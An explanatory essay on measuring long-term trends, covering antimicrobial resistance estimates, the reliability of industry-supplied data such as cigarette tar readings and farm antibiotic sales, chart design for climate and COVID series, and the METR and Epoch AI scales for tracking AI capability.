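The best-known figure from this study is 39 million deaths, the sum of attributable deaths from 2025 to 2050, or about 1.5 million a year. It is easy to confuse with O'Neill's annual figure. Shetty (2026) was still using it in November 2026, in *Without Urgent Action, AMR Could Cause 39 Million Deaths By 2050*.

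GRAM's total of 1.91 million attributable deaths seems a better match for O'Neill's 10 million than its total of associated deaths, because KPMG's method estimated the extra deaths due to resistance. The attributable total is about a fifth of O'Neill's figure. Naghavi and colleagues use associated deaths for the comparison, which makes the two studies look fairly close. No exact comparison is possible, because O'Neill included malaria and HIV, while GRAM covers many more kinds of bacteria.

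De Kraker and Harbarth (2022), in *Global burden of antimicrobial resistance*, call GRAM's method more thorough than earlier ones but object that its starting point, the share of deaths involving infection, came from only 16 of 204 countries. More than 60 percent of those data came from the United States. The 2024 study raised the number of countries to 23. It still assumes that resistance to a given drug increases the risk of death equally everywhere, and where laboratories have measured little, it estimates resistance partly from antibiotic sales. Data from before 2000 are very sparse, so the early part of the trend comes largely from the model. The published range for attributable deaths in 2021, 1.00 to 1.28 million, is probably too narrow because it can't fully allow for mistaken assumptions.

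Even a perfect count of deaths would be a poor measure of resistance. Naghavi and colleagues separated the causes of the change in deaths associated with resistance between 1990 and 2019. Growing resistance alone would have added 675,000 deaths a year, and a larger and older population would have added 2.5 million. A lower death rate from sepsis, the organ failure that severe infections can cause, reduced the total by 3.1 million. After some smaller effects, the total rose by only 163,000, so someone looking only at deaths would hardly have noticed that resistance was growing.

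### Why resistance has no single famous curve

Resistant bacteria don't mix across the planet as carbon dioxide does, so measurements from a hospital in Athens can't represent resistance in Oslo. Resistance also has to be measured separately for different bacteria and drugs. WHO estimated resistance for 93 combinations of infection, bacterium and drug in 2023, but could give trends for only 16.

Trends also differ between countries and between bacteria. MRSA infections fell steeply in England, but GRAM estimates that attributable deaths from MRSA worldwide rose from 57,200 in 1990 to 130,000 in 2021, while those from resistant pneumococcus fell from 258,000 to 155,000. An average such as WHO's one in six depends on which combinations of bacteria and antibiotics it includes and how it weights them. It can also change when a new country starts to report.

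Okeke, de Kraker and colleagues argue in *The scope of the antimicrobial resistance challenge* (2024) that every country needs a system to track resistance and antibiotic use. These systems need laboratories and steady funding, but Britain has ended the Fleming Fund, which paid for surveillance in poorer countries and helped pay for GRAM.

The UN's Sustainable Development Goals track bloodstream infections with two selected bacteria, MRSA and *E. coli* that resists a common group of antibiotics, instead of using an overall average. This is closer to the English approach, but the indicator is a percentage of the patients tested, so a country can improve its figure by testing more people.

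## Using data supplied by the industry being tracked

Farmers' use of antibiotics helps resistant bacteria spread, so governments want to know how much farmers use. The companies that make and sell the drugs have the best records of what farmers buy. Regulators often have to rely on company records like these, because sales figures and test results may not exist anywhere else. AI companies, for instance, hold the records of their research and of how people use their models.

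Company data are also cheap. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices advertising, ran a cigarette-testing laboratory from 1967 to 1987. Peeler gives cost as the main reason for closing it in *Cigarette Testing and the Federal Trade Commission*. The FTC also believed it could get the same figures elsewhere and check the industry's results by other means. Its laboratory had been unusual, since most industries test their own products under government rules.

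A company can spoil a series without faking any readings. It can choose a convenient definition, leave things out, design its product to do well on the test, report late, or withhold its findings for decades. It can also stop supplying data. Twitter ended free access to its data in 2023, so the study of Twitter posts about the weather would now be expensive to continue.

### How manufacturers beat the smoking machine

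In the 1950s American cigarette companies advertised how little tar their brands produced. Tar is the sticky residue of smoke and contains many of the substances that cause cancer. The companies used different tests, so smokers couldn't compare the figures, and in 1960 the industry agreed to stop advertising them. The FTC allowed tar and nicotine figures again in 1966 if they came from one standard test, the Cambridge Filter Method.

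In this test a machine takes a 35-millilitre puff lasting two seconds, once a minute, until the cigarette has burned down to a set length. Industry researchers picked these puff settings arbitrarily in the 1930s, according to the National Cancer Institute's *Risks Associated with Smoking Cigarettes with Low Machine-Measured Yields of Tar* (2001). The FTC knew that people smoke differently from the machine and from each other, but it wanted a fair comparison between brands. Someone who smoked a cigarette rated at 10 mg of tar and one rated at 20 mg the same way would get half as much tar from the first.

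But people didn't smoke them in the same way. To lower the readings, manufacturers put rings of tiny holes in the filter, so that the machine drew in air along with the smoke. Smokers who wanted their usual dose of nicotine could make up for the air by taking bigger puffs. If air makes up a share d of each puff, it takes a puff of 35 ÷ (1 − d) ml to get as much smoke as from 35 ml without the holes:

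| Brand | Air in each puff | Puff needed |
|---|---|---|
| Marlboro | 13% | 40 ml |
| Virginia Slims Light 100 | 40% | 58 ml |
| Carlton 100 | 83% | 206 ml |

Across 32 studies, smokers' puffs averaged 43 ml and came every 34 seconds. A 206 ml puff is impractical, but smokers could also cover the holes with their lips or fingers, which the machine did not do. In two studies by the manufacturer Philip Morris, a smoker drew nearly 1,400 ml of smoke from a Carlton, almost five times as much as the machine drew.

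The official series showed great progress. Between 1968 and 1997 the average tar reading, weighted by sales, fell from 21.6 to 12.0 mg per cigarette, and the average nicotine reading fell from 1.35 to 0.89 mg. To find out what smokers actually absorbed, researchers measured cotinine, a substance the body makes from nicotine. Jarvis and colleagues did this for 2,031 smokers in a 1998 English health survey. These are their results, in mg of nicotine per cigarette:

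| Average machine reading | Estimated amount absorbed |
|---|---|
| 0.14 | 1.17 |
| 0.57 | 1.22 |
| 0.91 | 1.31 |

The reading for the strongest group of brands was 6.5 times that for the weakest, but smokers of the strongest brands absorbed only 12 percent more nicotine per cigarette.

A survey can't show what happens when one person switches brands, because people with a strong need for nicotine may avoid the weakest ones. Experiments can, and they usually express the result as a degree of compensation:

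C = 1 − log(intake after ÷ intake before) ÷ log(reading after ÷ reading before)

C is 0 if a smoker's intake falls in proportion to the machine reading, and 1 if it doesn't fall at all. In a six-month trial of 434 smokers, those who switched to brands with about half their usual reading had a C of about 0.79.

Compensation was weaker for the very lightest brands. In *Smoking cigarettes of low nicotine yield does not reduce nicotine intake*, a study of Japanese men, smokers of 0.1 mg brands had 53 percent as much cotinine in their urine as smokers of brands averaging 1.1 mg. Treating the two groups as one group before and after a switch gives a C of about 0.73. The lightest brands probably delivered less nicotine than the others, but far more than the packet implied.

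It was harder to establish whether the new cigarettes were safer. Several studies found less lung cancer among smokers of low-tar brands, but these smokers may also have been keener to quit, which would lower their risk regardless of brand. The American Cancer Society ran two large studies more than 20 years apart. Smokers in the later study used brands with much lower tar readings, yet had a higher risk of lung cancer, even after researchers adjusted for how much and how long they had smoked. The National Cancer Institute concluded that 50 years of changes in cigarette design had not benefited public health.

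### Why the readings lasted until 2008

The FTC had several chances to change the test. In 1978 it considered inserting cigarettes less deeply into the machine, but decided against it. The change would have broken the continuity of the series, and nobody had shown that the new depth was closer to how people smoke. Continuity is usually useful, but here it helped preserve a measurement that was becoming less meaningful.

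In 1981, the Barclay brand was rated at 1 mg of tar because channels in its filter stayed open in the smoking machine. Rival companies complained that smokers' lips crushed the channels, and the FTC revoked the rating and estimated the correct figure at 3 to 7 mg. The rivals had no competitive reason to complain about ordinary ventilation holes, because they used them too. Philip Morris and two other companies told the FTC that smokers' compensation for lower yields was irrelevant to the test.

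After the FTC closed its laboratory, an industry laboratory did most of the cigarette testing. A contractor for the FTC could inspect it without notice and had almost unrestricted access. These inspections could show whether the smoking machine was taking 35 ml puffs correctly, but not whether 35 ml was still a sensible puff volume.

The companies knew more than they told the regulator. According to an internal memo on Marlboro and Marlboro Lights, tests on smokers had shown by 1975 that light and regular cigarettes delivered the same amounts of tar and nicotine. The National Cancer Institute's experts could cite the memo in 2001 because millions of pages of company files had become public by then.

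The FTC withdrew its 1966 guidance on 26 November 2008. Its notice in the Federal Register (2008) calls the readings "confusing at best" and likely to mislead smokers who expect less tar from lower-rated brands. All four major American manufacturers opposed the decision, and Philip Morris warned that companies would again advertise figures from incompatible tests. In a separate statement, one commissioner complained that decades-old company research on smokers' actual intake had never reached the FTC.

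Manufacturers continued to measure nicotine yields by machine. *Trends in Manufacturer-Reported Nicotine Yields in Cigarettes Sold in the United States* finds that the average yield rose by about 4 percent between 2013 and 2016. These measurements alone can't show whether smokers absorbed more nicotine.

### Antibiotics sold and antibiotics used

In the United States, the best-known totals for farm antibiotic sales used to come from the Animal Health Institute, a trade association that surveyed its own members. It put sales in the late 1990s at about 8 million kg a year. In 2001 the Union of Concerned Scientists, a campaign group, estimated that farmers were giving about 11 million kg a year to livestock that were not sick. Outsiders couldn't settle the dispute because they couldn't see the companies' records.

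A 2008 law required drug companies to report their sales to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) every year. Starting with the reports for 2016, they have also had to estimate how much goes to cattle, pigs, chickens and turkeys. The FDA's *Questions and Answers* explains that the agency is not allowed to name individual companies. If fewer than three companies sell a class of drug, the agency may publish sales of that class only as part of a larger total.

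American sales of livestock antibiotics that also matter in human medicine came to 6.1 million kg in 2023, according to CIDRAP's *FDA report shows small decline in sales of antibiotics for food-producing animals* (2024). The FDA reported that sales rose by 16 percent in 2024 but were still 27 percent below their 2015 peak. EWG, an environmental campaign group, points to a 79 percent jump in sales for chickens in *Sharp rise in livestock antibiotic use threatens life-saving medications* (2026) and argues that meat production grew far too little to explain the overall rise. The FDA mentions outbreaks of poultry disease as a possible reason but can't say how much they contributed, because the United States doesn't collect nationally representative data on what farmers give their animals, or why.

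Europe's scheme was voluntary at first, and governments rather than companies decided whether to take part. It grew from 9 countries to 31. The Federation of Veterinarians of Europe (2025) says it contributed to a 50 percent fall in sales over 12 years, though national policies also changed in that period. Since January 2024, reporting has been compulsory for the 27 EU countries, Iceland and Norway.

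The voluntary scheme covered two more countries than the law does now, and sales fell while it ran. Sales rose in each of the first two years of the compulsory system, which starts with data for 2023. The obligation to report is unlikely to have caused the increase and didn't prevent it, but it does stop a government from dropping out when its figures look bad.

The EU can demand data on the use of veterinary antibiotics as well as their sales. Sales figures don't show which species received a drug licensed for several, whether the farmer gave it this year or stored it, or what illness it was for. Counting by weight is also misleading, because a drug that works at 5 mg per kilogram of body weight adds a quarter as much to the total as one that needs 20 mg, even if both treat the same pig. A country could therefore reduce its tonnage by switching to more potent drugs, including some that doctors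 want to keep for people.

Data on use are much harder to collect than data on sales, even when the law requires them. The European Medicines Agency's *European sales and use of antimicrobials for veterinary medicine* (2025) reports that in 26 of the 29 countries, the data covered at least 98 percent of sales in 2024. But countries with at least 90 percent coverage of use accounted for only 51 percent of the EU's pigs and 23 percent of its cattle, by weight. The agency decided not to publish EU totals for use because they could mislead.

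The figures also depend on how the agency estimates the animals' weight. It gives EU sales for 2024 as 46.1 mg per kilogram of livestock using its newer method, but as 89.6 mg using the older one. It keeps the older method for measuring progress towards the EU's 2030 target because the 2018 baseline, 118.3 mg, depends on it. Comparing 46.1 mg with that baseline would wrongly suggest that the EU had already met its goal of halving sales.

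### A banned gas in the air

CFC-11, a gas once widely used to make insulating foam, damages the ozone layer. The Montreal Protocol, a 1987 treaty, required countries to stop producing it by 2010. Governments report their production to the United Nations, and the reported total had been close to zero since 2006. *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11* (Montzka, Dutton and colleagues, 2018) compared these reports with measurements of the air.

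The atmospheric concentration of CFC-11 fell by a steady 2.1 parts per trillion (ppt) a year from 2002 to 2012, but by only about 1.0 ppt a year between mid-2015 and mid-2017. It should have fallen faster each year, because old foam still leaks CFC-11 but should leak less as the gas in it runs out.

CFC-11 emissions can be roughly estimated from the gas's concentration in the air. Sunlight high in the atmosphere destroys about 1/57.5 of the CFC-11 each year. With about 230 ppt in the air, that removes 4 ppt a year. If the concentration falls by only 1 ppt a year, new emissions must be replacing the other 3 ppt, which weigh about 70,000 tonnes. Montzka and colleagues used a fuller model and estimated emissions of 67,000 tonnes a year for 2014 to 2016, up from 54,000 for 2002 to 2012, an increase of 13,000 ± 5,000 tonnes a year.

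Changes in upper-atmosphere circulation could have produced part of this signal, and the researchers' simulations suggested that the true increase might be only half as large. But two other observations pointed to new emissions. The difference in concentration between the northern and southern hemispheres grew by 50 percent, and at Mauna Loa, autumn air rich in CFC-11 also began to contain higher levels of other industrial gases, carried by winds from eastern Asia. Faster leaks from old foam seemed an unlikely explanation, so the researchers concluded that someone was probably making the gas without reporting it.

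In July 2018 the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, reported that 18 Chinese companies had admitted using CFC-11 in foam. The next year Matthew Rigby and colleagues used measurements from South Korea and Japan to trace an increase in emissions of about 7,000 tonnes a year to eastern China, mainly the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. That was at least 40 percent of the global rise. China tightened enforcement, and two studies published in 2021 found that emissions had fallen sharply. Global emissions in 2019 were about 52,000 tonnes, close to their level before the increase.

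The air measurements detected the increase without any producer's cooperation, but the paper that revealed it came out about five years after the increase began. The measurements also couldn't identify a factory, so investigators had to do that on the ground.

### Methane that nobody had counted

Figures supplied by an industry can be far too low even if nobody hides anything. Oil and gas companies have often estimated their methane leaks by counting valves, tanks and other equipment and multiplying by standard leak rates. This method misses the extra gas that escapes when a valve jams open.

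In 2024 Evan Sherwin and colleagues estimated from nearly a million aircraft measurements that about 3 percent of the gas produced in six American oil and gas regions was escaping. That is roughly three times the rate in the US government's inventory, which relies heavily on standard leak rates and company reports. Their estimates ranged from under 1 percent in one region to almost 10 percent in another. In most of the surveys, fewer than 2 percent of well sites caused more than half of the emissions from wells, so an average leak rate is a poor guide to any one company's emissions.

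Aerial surveys measure each site only briefly, and the researchers had to model leaks too small to detect from the air. The six regions may also not represent the whole country. Still, these uncertainties are small compared with a threefold gap.

### Safeguards, from weakest to strongest

| Safeguard | Main problem it prevents | Where it existed |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed definition | Companies measuring in different ways | Cigarettes from 1966; farm antibiotic sales; CFC-11 |
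| Legal duty to report | Companies or countries dropping out | US antibiotic sales since 2008, European sales since 2024; CFC-11, for governments |
| Audit | Careless or false readings | Cigarettes, through unannounced inspections |
| Access to raw records | Companies holding back findings | Cigarettes, but only after company files became public |
| Outside measurement | Omissions, and products designed for the test | CFC-11 and methane; cotinine in smokers, but not as part of the official series |

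The order of these safeguards is a judgement, and each covers something the others miss. A law lasts only as long as governments support it. In September 2025, for example, the US Environmental Protection Agency proposed suspending most greenhouse gas reporting by the oil and gas industry until 2034. Cigarette testing had a fixed definition and a good audit, but its results still misled smokers for decades. Earlier access to the companies' research would have revealed the problem sooner.

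An outside measurement is the strongest safeguard because the company controls neither the instrument nor the sample. It requires something that leaves the company's premises, such as a gas in the air or cotinine in a customer's blood. A distant station can't measure how much antibiotic each farmer uses, so regulators still depend on records from companies, vets and farms. A regular survey of smokers' cotinine could have provided this check for cigarettes. Researchers were already comparing cotinine with machine readings in the early 1980s, about 25 years before the FTC withdrew its guidance.

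## Drawing a series so that non-specialists read it correctly

Most people who know the Mauna Loa carbon dioxide record know it as a graph, the Keeling curve, a sawtooth line that climbs and gets steeper. Each tooth is one year's seasonal cycle, so a viewer can compare the seasonal swing with the long-term rise by eye. In the 1960s the rise took more than six years to exceed the seasonal swing of about 5.6 ppm, but at the pace of 2020 to 2025 it takes about two.

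Other series are harder to draw because the person making the chart has to choose the axes, scale, baseline and amount of smoothing, and any of these choices can mislead readers even if every number is correct.

### Where the axes start and end

Charts of the Keeling curve usually start a little above 300 ppm instead of at zero. On an axis from 310 to 430 ppm, the rise from 316 ppm in 1959 to 427 ppm in 2025 fills 93 percent of the height. On an axis from 0 to 450 ppm, it fills 25 percent, and the seasonal cycle almost disappears. The narrower range shows more detail, but a hasty reader could think that carbon dioxide had multiplied, when it has risen by 35 percent. Bars would be much more misleading, because readers compare their lengths. If the bars started at 310 ppm, the one for 2025 would be almost 20 times as long as the one for 1959.

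An axis with too wide a range can also mislead. In December 2015 the American magazine National Review posted a chart of global temperature on an axis from −10 to 110°F, which made more than a century of warming look like a flat line. That axis spans 67°C, and the last ice age was only about 6°C colder than the nineteenth century, so even an ice age would have looked like a modest dip. A better range makes a change that matters in practice easy to see.

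The year a chart starts can change the trend readers see. A temperature chart that begins in 1998, an unusually hot El Niño year, shows less warming than one that begins a few years earlier or later.

Readers can also give the last point on a chart too much weight. *How to overcome end-point bias in the media to make smarter decisions* describes a tendency to read a recent blip as the reversal of a long trend. After Arctic sea ice reached a record low in 2012 and partly recovered in 2013, Fox News reported that it was up 60 percent. Bruce Hardy and Kathleen Hall Jamieson found that even liberals and moderates were less likely to answer correctly after seeing that story.

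NASA's graph of sea ice ended with the same upward point. Guilbeault, Becker and Centola showed it to 2,400 Americans, half conservative and half liberal, and asked them how much ice there would be in 2025 (*Social Learning and Partisan Bias in the Interpretation of Climate Trends*, 2018). Everyone answered three times and earned more for accurate answers. Some people worked alone. Others belonged to networks of 20 conservatives and 20 liberals, and saw the average estimate of four other members before revising their answers.

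At first, about 61 percent of conservatives and 74 percent of liberals correctly expected ice to fall below its level at the end of the graph. Sloane reports in *Can Social Media Networks Reduce Political Polarization on Climate Change?* that these shares rose to 88 and 86 percent when conservatives and liberals saw each other's estimates in mixed networks without party labels. Among people working alone, they rose by only 3 and 5 percentage points. When the researchers put the two parties' logos on the screen, the benefit of seeing other people's estimates disappeared.

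The participants saw only numbers and never discussed the graph, although the university's press release refers to letting people talk to each other. Mixing the two sides seemed to help conservatives, since only 71 percent of them were right at the end in all-conservative networks, but the researchers ran only five such networks. They also used a single question and did not test a better graph. Adding a trend line, or a note explaining the last point, would be much easier for a publisher than arranging readers into networks.

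Readers' politics may also affect which part of a curve they look at. In *Motivated Attention in Climate Change Perception and Action*, liberals looked more at the rising part of a temperature curve than conservatives did, and gave higher estimates of the warming. The researchers call this evidence preliminary.

### Linear and logarithmic scales

Equal distances represent equal amounts on a linear axis and equal ratios on a logarithmic one, so on a logarithmic axis the step from 10 to 100 is as tall as the step from 100 to 1,000. Growth by a constant percentage appears as a straight line, and its slope shows how fast the quantity is multiplying. Logarithmic axes therefore suit epidemics and other fast-growing series, such as AI time horizons (the length of task that AI models can complete). But they can make the latest increase look no bigger than earlier ones even when it is the largest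 in absolute terms.

In *The public doesn't understand logarithmic graphs often used to portray COVID-19*, Romano, Sotis and colleagues (2020) showed about 2,000 US residents the same curve of American deaths on either a linear or a logarithmic scale. They asked in which of two weeks deaths had increased more. With the linear chart 84 percent answered correctly, and with the logarithmic chart only 41 percent, which is worse than guessing. Both groups were about equally confident. When asked to predict the total a week later, people gave an average of 63,429 with the linear chart and 71,250 with the logarithmic one. The actual total was 54,256.

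Other experiments have favoured the logarithmic scale, and *Is my visualization better than yours?* (2023) offers a good explanation for the conflict. It reports a test of 95 Lithuanian students with invented case counts for three countries:

| Task | Correct with linear scale | Correct with logarithmic scale |
|---|---|---|
| Read the number of cases on one day | 86% | 42% |
| Judge which country's path another would follow | 60% | 96% |

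In the reading task, the point for the day in question lay halfway between 100 and 1,000 on the logarithmic axis. Its value was √(100 × 1,000), or about 316, but many students chose 500. Computer science students did no better overall than language students. In the forecasting task, a country early in a large outbreak looked on the linear chart like a country with a small one.

A linear chart is better for showing how much has happened, and a logarithmic chart is better for comparing rates of growth. A short lesson reduced readers' errors with both scales. Printing the numbers may also help. In *How well do ordinary Americans forecast the growth of COVID-19?*, Fansher, Adkins and colleagues (2022) found that people forecast cases more accurately from a table than from a line graph, though those given the graph were more confident.

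### Baselines, smoothing and the warming stripes

The choice of baseline affects how a temperature chart looks, but not its slope. Measuring temperatures against the 1981–2010 average instead of the 1850–1900 average makes the nineteenth century look abnormally cold, rather than recent years abnormally hot. A chart should state its baseline, especially if readers may compare it with a policy target.

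Smoothing replaces each value with an average of the values around it. A 12-month average removes the seasonal cycle from the Keeling curve and makes changes in the pace of the rise easier to see. A 20-year average of global temperature removes most of the effect of El Niño. But smoothing also spreads a sudden change over many years, and it lacks the data it needs at the end of the series, where readers look for recent changes. A 20-year average centred on 2025 needs data up to about 2035, so the chart-maker must either stop the smoothed line ten years early or guess the missing values. Drawing the unsmoothed values faintly behind the line lets readers see what the averaging removed.

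Ed Hawkins, a climate scientist at the University of Reading, designed his warming stripes to show little besides the trend. Each year is a vertical band, blue if colder than average and red if warmer, with darker shades for larger differences. The stripes have no axes, numbers or words. SciCommBites' *Graphs that make the frog jump* reproduces the global version for 1850 to 2024, which uses the average for 1961 to 2010. An earlier baseline would turn many of the blue stripes red.

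The stripes show the direction of change at a glance, even on a scarf, but not how many degrees the planet has warmed or how certain the early values are. Hawkins also scales each country's colours to its own year-to-year variation, so two countries with similar stripes may have warmed by different amounts.

### A temperature curve or a frozen lake

A chart can also turn values into a yes-or-no event. The table gives invented temperatures for 12 winters in a town whose lake freezes when the winter average is below 0°C, and draws them in two ways:

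| Winter | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average, °C | −1.4 | −0.9 | −1.2 | −0.6 | −0.8 | −0.3 | −0.5 | +0.2 | −0.1 | +0.4 | +0.1 | +0.6 |
| Drawn as heights | ▁ | ▃ | ▂ | ▄ | ▃ | ▅ | ▄ | ▇ | ▆ | ▇ | ▆ | █ |
| Frozen (●) or not (○) | ● | ● | ● | ● | ● | ● | ● | ○ | ● | ○ | ○ | ○ |

The heights climb unevenly but at about the same pace throughout, while the circles make it look as if something happened around winter 8. If the lake needed −0.7°C to freeze, the change would seem to come around winter 4, even though the weather was the same. Clinical breakpoints in resistance testing have the same weakness, because when a gradual change becomes visible depends on where the threshold is set.

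In *Binary climate data visuals amplify perceived impact of climate change*, Liu, Snell and colleagues (2025) tested how people react to the two kinds of chart. Participants read about a fictional town where people traditionally skated on the lake. They then saw either the town's winter temperatures or whether the lake froze each year, with equally strong trends, and rated how much climate change had affected the town. The average rating on a ten-point scale was 7.5 for the lake record and 6.6 for the temperatures, according to SciCommBites. With data from real lakes, the averages were 7.8 and 6.7.

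Across the main experiments, with 799 people, viewers of the lake chart gave ratings that averaged 0.40 standard deviations higher than those from viewers of the temperature chart, with a 95 percent range of 0.26 to 0.54. If the ratings follow a bell curve, a random viewer of the lake chart would give a higher rating than a random viewer of the temperature chart about 61 percent of the time. According to Grist, the effect persisted when the researchers added a trend line to the temperature chart.

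In a follow-up experiment, 73 percent of those who saw the lake record noticed a point of sudden change, compared with 56 percent of those who saw temperatures. The researchers call this an "illusion" because the underlying change was gradual. That makes the method awkward for anyone who wants opponents to trust their series. Publishing the temperatures beside the lake record would at least let critics check where the threshold lies. People also care about the lake, so the yes-or-no format may not explain the whole difference.

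Rachit Dubey, one of the researchers, told Grist that the study explains why the warming stripes are so popular. This is plausible, but the team did not test the stripes, which have many shades instead of two.

### The hockey stick

Thermometers cover much of the world only from about 1850. For earlier centuries, climatologists rely on proxies, natural records that vary with temperature, such as tree rings, corals and ice cores. In 1998 Michael Mann, Raymond Bradley and Malcolm Hughes published a reconstruction of northern hemisphere temperatures back to 1400, and a year later they extended it to the year 1000. They built it in four steps:

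1. They condensed large groups of tree-ring records into a few shared patterns, using principal component analysis, which finds the combinations that account for most of the variation.
2. They compared the proxies with thermometer readings from 1902 to 1980 to learn how they related to temperature.
3. They checked the result against older thermometer readings, from 1854 to 1901, which they had left out of the comparison.
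4. They applied the relationship to earlier centuries, using fewer proxies the further back they went.

The temperature curve fell slightly for 900 years and then rose sharply, so it was nicknamed the "hockey stick". The IPCC featured it prominently in its 2001 report, with proxy values in blue and thermometer readings in red so that readers could see where the two were joined. Readers could not see this on the 1999 WMO cover, which the Russell review criticised. A grey band on the IPCC chart showed the 95 percent range of uncertainty. The nickname describes only the smoothed line, although in the early centuries the band was wider than the line's ups and downs.

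The error band was also incomplete because it reflected only how poorly the proxies had matched thermometer readings. It could not include errors from choosing an unsuitable method or unsuitable trees. The Canadian critics Stephen McIntyre and Ross McKitrick attacked those choices in 2003 and 2005.

McIntyre and McKitrick's main statistical objection was that Mann's team had measured each record from its average for 1902 to 1980, whereas principal component analysis normally uses the record's own long-term average. An invented record that stays at 0 for 400 years and at 1 for the next 80 shows the effect. Its squared deviations from its overall average of 1/6 add up to 400 × (1/6)² + 80 × (5/6)², or about 67. Its squared deviations from its average over the last 80 years add up to 400, so the record counts six times as much just because its end differs from the rest. When they fed random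 series with strong autocorrelation into the method, the leading pattern nearly always had a hockey-stick shape.

Mann's defenders replied that a leading pattern is only an intermediate step in reconstructing temperature. With the normal average, the hockey-stick pattern in the North American trees dropped from first place to fourth, but including it still gave nearly the same reconstruction. McIntyre and McKitrick answered that the early part of the curve then depended heavily on bristlecone pines from the western United States, which may have grown faster in the twentieth century for reasons other than warmth. They also pointed out that the fifteenth-century part of the reconstruction had almost no year-to-year correlation with the older thermometer readings.

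In 2006 a committee of the US National Research Council, chaired by the climate scientist Gerald North, agreed that the averaging method was wrong but found that it had little effect on the final curve. It also advised against using trees like the bristlecones. The committee had high confidence that the late twentieth century was warmer than any comparable period in the previous 400 years. It called the same claim about the previous 1,000 years only "plausible", and had even less confidence that the 1990s were the warmest decade and 1998 the warmest year. A separate report for Congress by the statistician Edward Wegman endorsed the criticism of the method, but did not work out how a correction would change the temperature curve.

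Later reconstructions still show the hockey stick's sharp recent rise, but often with more variation in the centuries before it. One by Anders Moberg and colleagues in 2005 had much larger swings before 1900. In 2019 the international PAGES 2k group applied seven statistical methods to a larger collection of proxies covering 2,000 years, and all seven showed exceptionally fast warming in the late twentieth century. These studies share many of their proxies, so they are only partly independent, but their methods differ from the one McIntyre and McKitrick criticised. The IPCC concluded in 2021 that the world had warmed faster since 1970 than in any other 50-year period of at least the last 2,000 years.

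### Understanding a chart and supporting a policy

There is fairly strong evidence that a chart's design affects how people read it, but much less that it affects which policies they support. In *Informing the Boiling Frog*, Liu and colleagues measured how serious people thought the impact was and left the question of action to future work. Guilbeault and colleagues found no lasting effect on participants' beliefs about climate change.

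The pandemic studies measured views on policy, but their results conflict. Ryan and Evers (2021), in *Graphs with logarithmic axes distort lay judgments*, analysed answers from 891 people. Those who saw logarithmic charts considered the virus less dangerous and were less supportive of closing businesses and banning gatherings. The differences were well under one point on a seven-point scale, but they held up in the preregistered analysis. In two other experiments, the researchers' preregistered tests of forecasting accuracy found no effect.

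The American study of death charts, Romano and colleagues' *The scale of COVID-19 graphs affects understanding, attitudes, and policy preferences* (2020), provides weaker evidence, although its summary says that the scale can alter policy preferences. In the detailed results, the two groups did not differ significantly on closing businesses, wearing masks or paying a tax for masks. Differences appeared only after the researchers adjusted for other answers, including whether people had understood the chart. Because the scale had strongly affected understanding, this adjustment can create a difference between groups that random assignment had made comparable.

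In *Logarithmic versus Linear Visualizations of COVID-19 Cases Do Not Affect Citizens’ Support*, Sevi, Mendoza Aviña and colleagues (2020) found that support for staying at home among 2,500 Canadians was the same whether they had seen a linear chart, a logarithmic chart or no chart. But 54 percent of them gave staying at home the maximum score of 10, which left little room for a chart to raise support. They had also been seeing such charts in the news for weeks.

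## Measuring AI capability over many years

The carbon dioxide record has run for 68 years on much the same scale. AI benchmarks stop being useful much sooner, because a score can't rise above 100 percent. Epoch AI's *Interpreting ECI* puts their useful life at one to three years. After that they are saturated, meaning the leading models solve nearly everything in them. If two models get 97 and 98 of 100 questions right, they differ by a single question, which may be faulty. A test that is far too hard also fails to distinguish between models, since they all score close to zero.

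Replacing a saturated benchmark with a harder one breaks the series. The same model may score 95 percent on the old test and 20 percent on the new one, and there is no fixed rate for converting one score into the other.

Two organisations have tried to build a scale that lasts longer than any single test. METR, a research non-profit, measures the difficulty of a task by how long a person takes to do it. The research group Epoch AI works out the difficulty of each test from AI models' scores on it.

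### Time horizons in human working time

METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to do its tasks against the clock. The human time for a task is the geometric mean of their successful attempts. An AI model then tries each task several times, usually six to eight, and a program marks each try as a pass or a fail. Models tend to pass the short tasks and fail the long ones. To describe the change from one to the other, METR fits a logistic curve, which has the shape of a stretched S:

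chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−β × (log h − log t)))

Here t is the time a human takes to do the task, h is the model's 50 percent time horizon (the task length at which its chance of success is one half), and β sets how steeply that chance falls as tasks get longer. If β is 1 (using natural logarithms), a hypothetical model with a two-hour horizon has an 80 percent chance of success on a 30-minute task and a 20 percent chance on an eight-hour task. Its 80 percent horizon is therefore 30 minutes.

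METR plots each model's horizon against its release date. In its first chart, from March 2025, the horizon of the leading models doubled about every seven months from 2019 on. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, point out that the method fits its curves without using release dates, so it doesn't build exponential growth into the chart.

### Linking tests through the models that took them

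The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) also uses a logistic curve, but without any human times. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives this formula:

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−α × (C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the benchmark's slope, which sets how quickly scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50 percent. Epoch AI estimates all three together from a large table of scores. Slopes differ a lot between benchmarks. To go from 20 to 80 percent on ARC-AGI, a model needs about 13 more points of capability, compared with about 35 on WeirdML, which is equally difficult.

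An invented example shows how the index connects models from different years. Take two tests that both have a slope of 0.1:

| | Easy test | Hard test |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 50% | 2% |
| Middle model | 88% | 12% |
| New model | 98% | 50% |

The middle model's score of 88 percent on the easy test puts it 20 points above that test's difficulty, and its score of 12 percent on the hard test puts it 20 points below that test's difficulty. The new model is therefore 40 points ahead of the old one, although neither test alone measures both of them well. The middle model links the two tests in the same way that overlapping measurements link two instruments.

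The method comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), and by mid-2026 the index combined 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. Epoch AI fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 points and GPT-5 at 150. It recalculates the whole index when new results arrive, so an old model's score can shift slightly even if nobody has retested it.

New tests are easier to add to the index than to METR's scale, but the index's points have no meaning outside it. According to Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index*, a gain of 5 points corresponded roughly to one doubling of METR's time horizon when the index was launched.

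### METR's splice of January 2026

By the end of 2025 METR was running short of hard tasks. Only 14 of its 170 tasks would take a person eight hours or more. In January 2026 METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53. This brought the total to 228, including 31 of that length. It also moved to different testing software.

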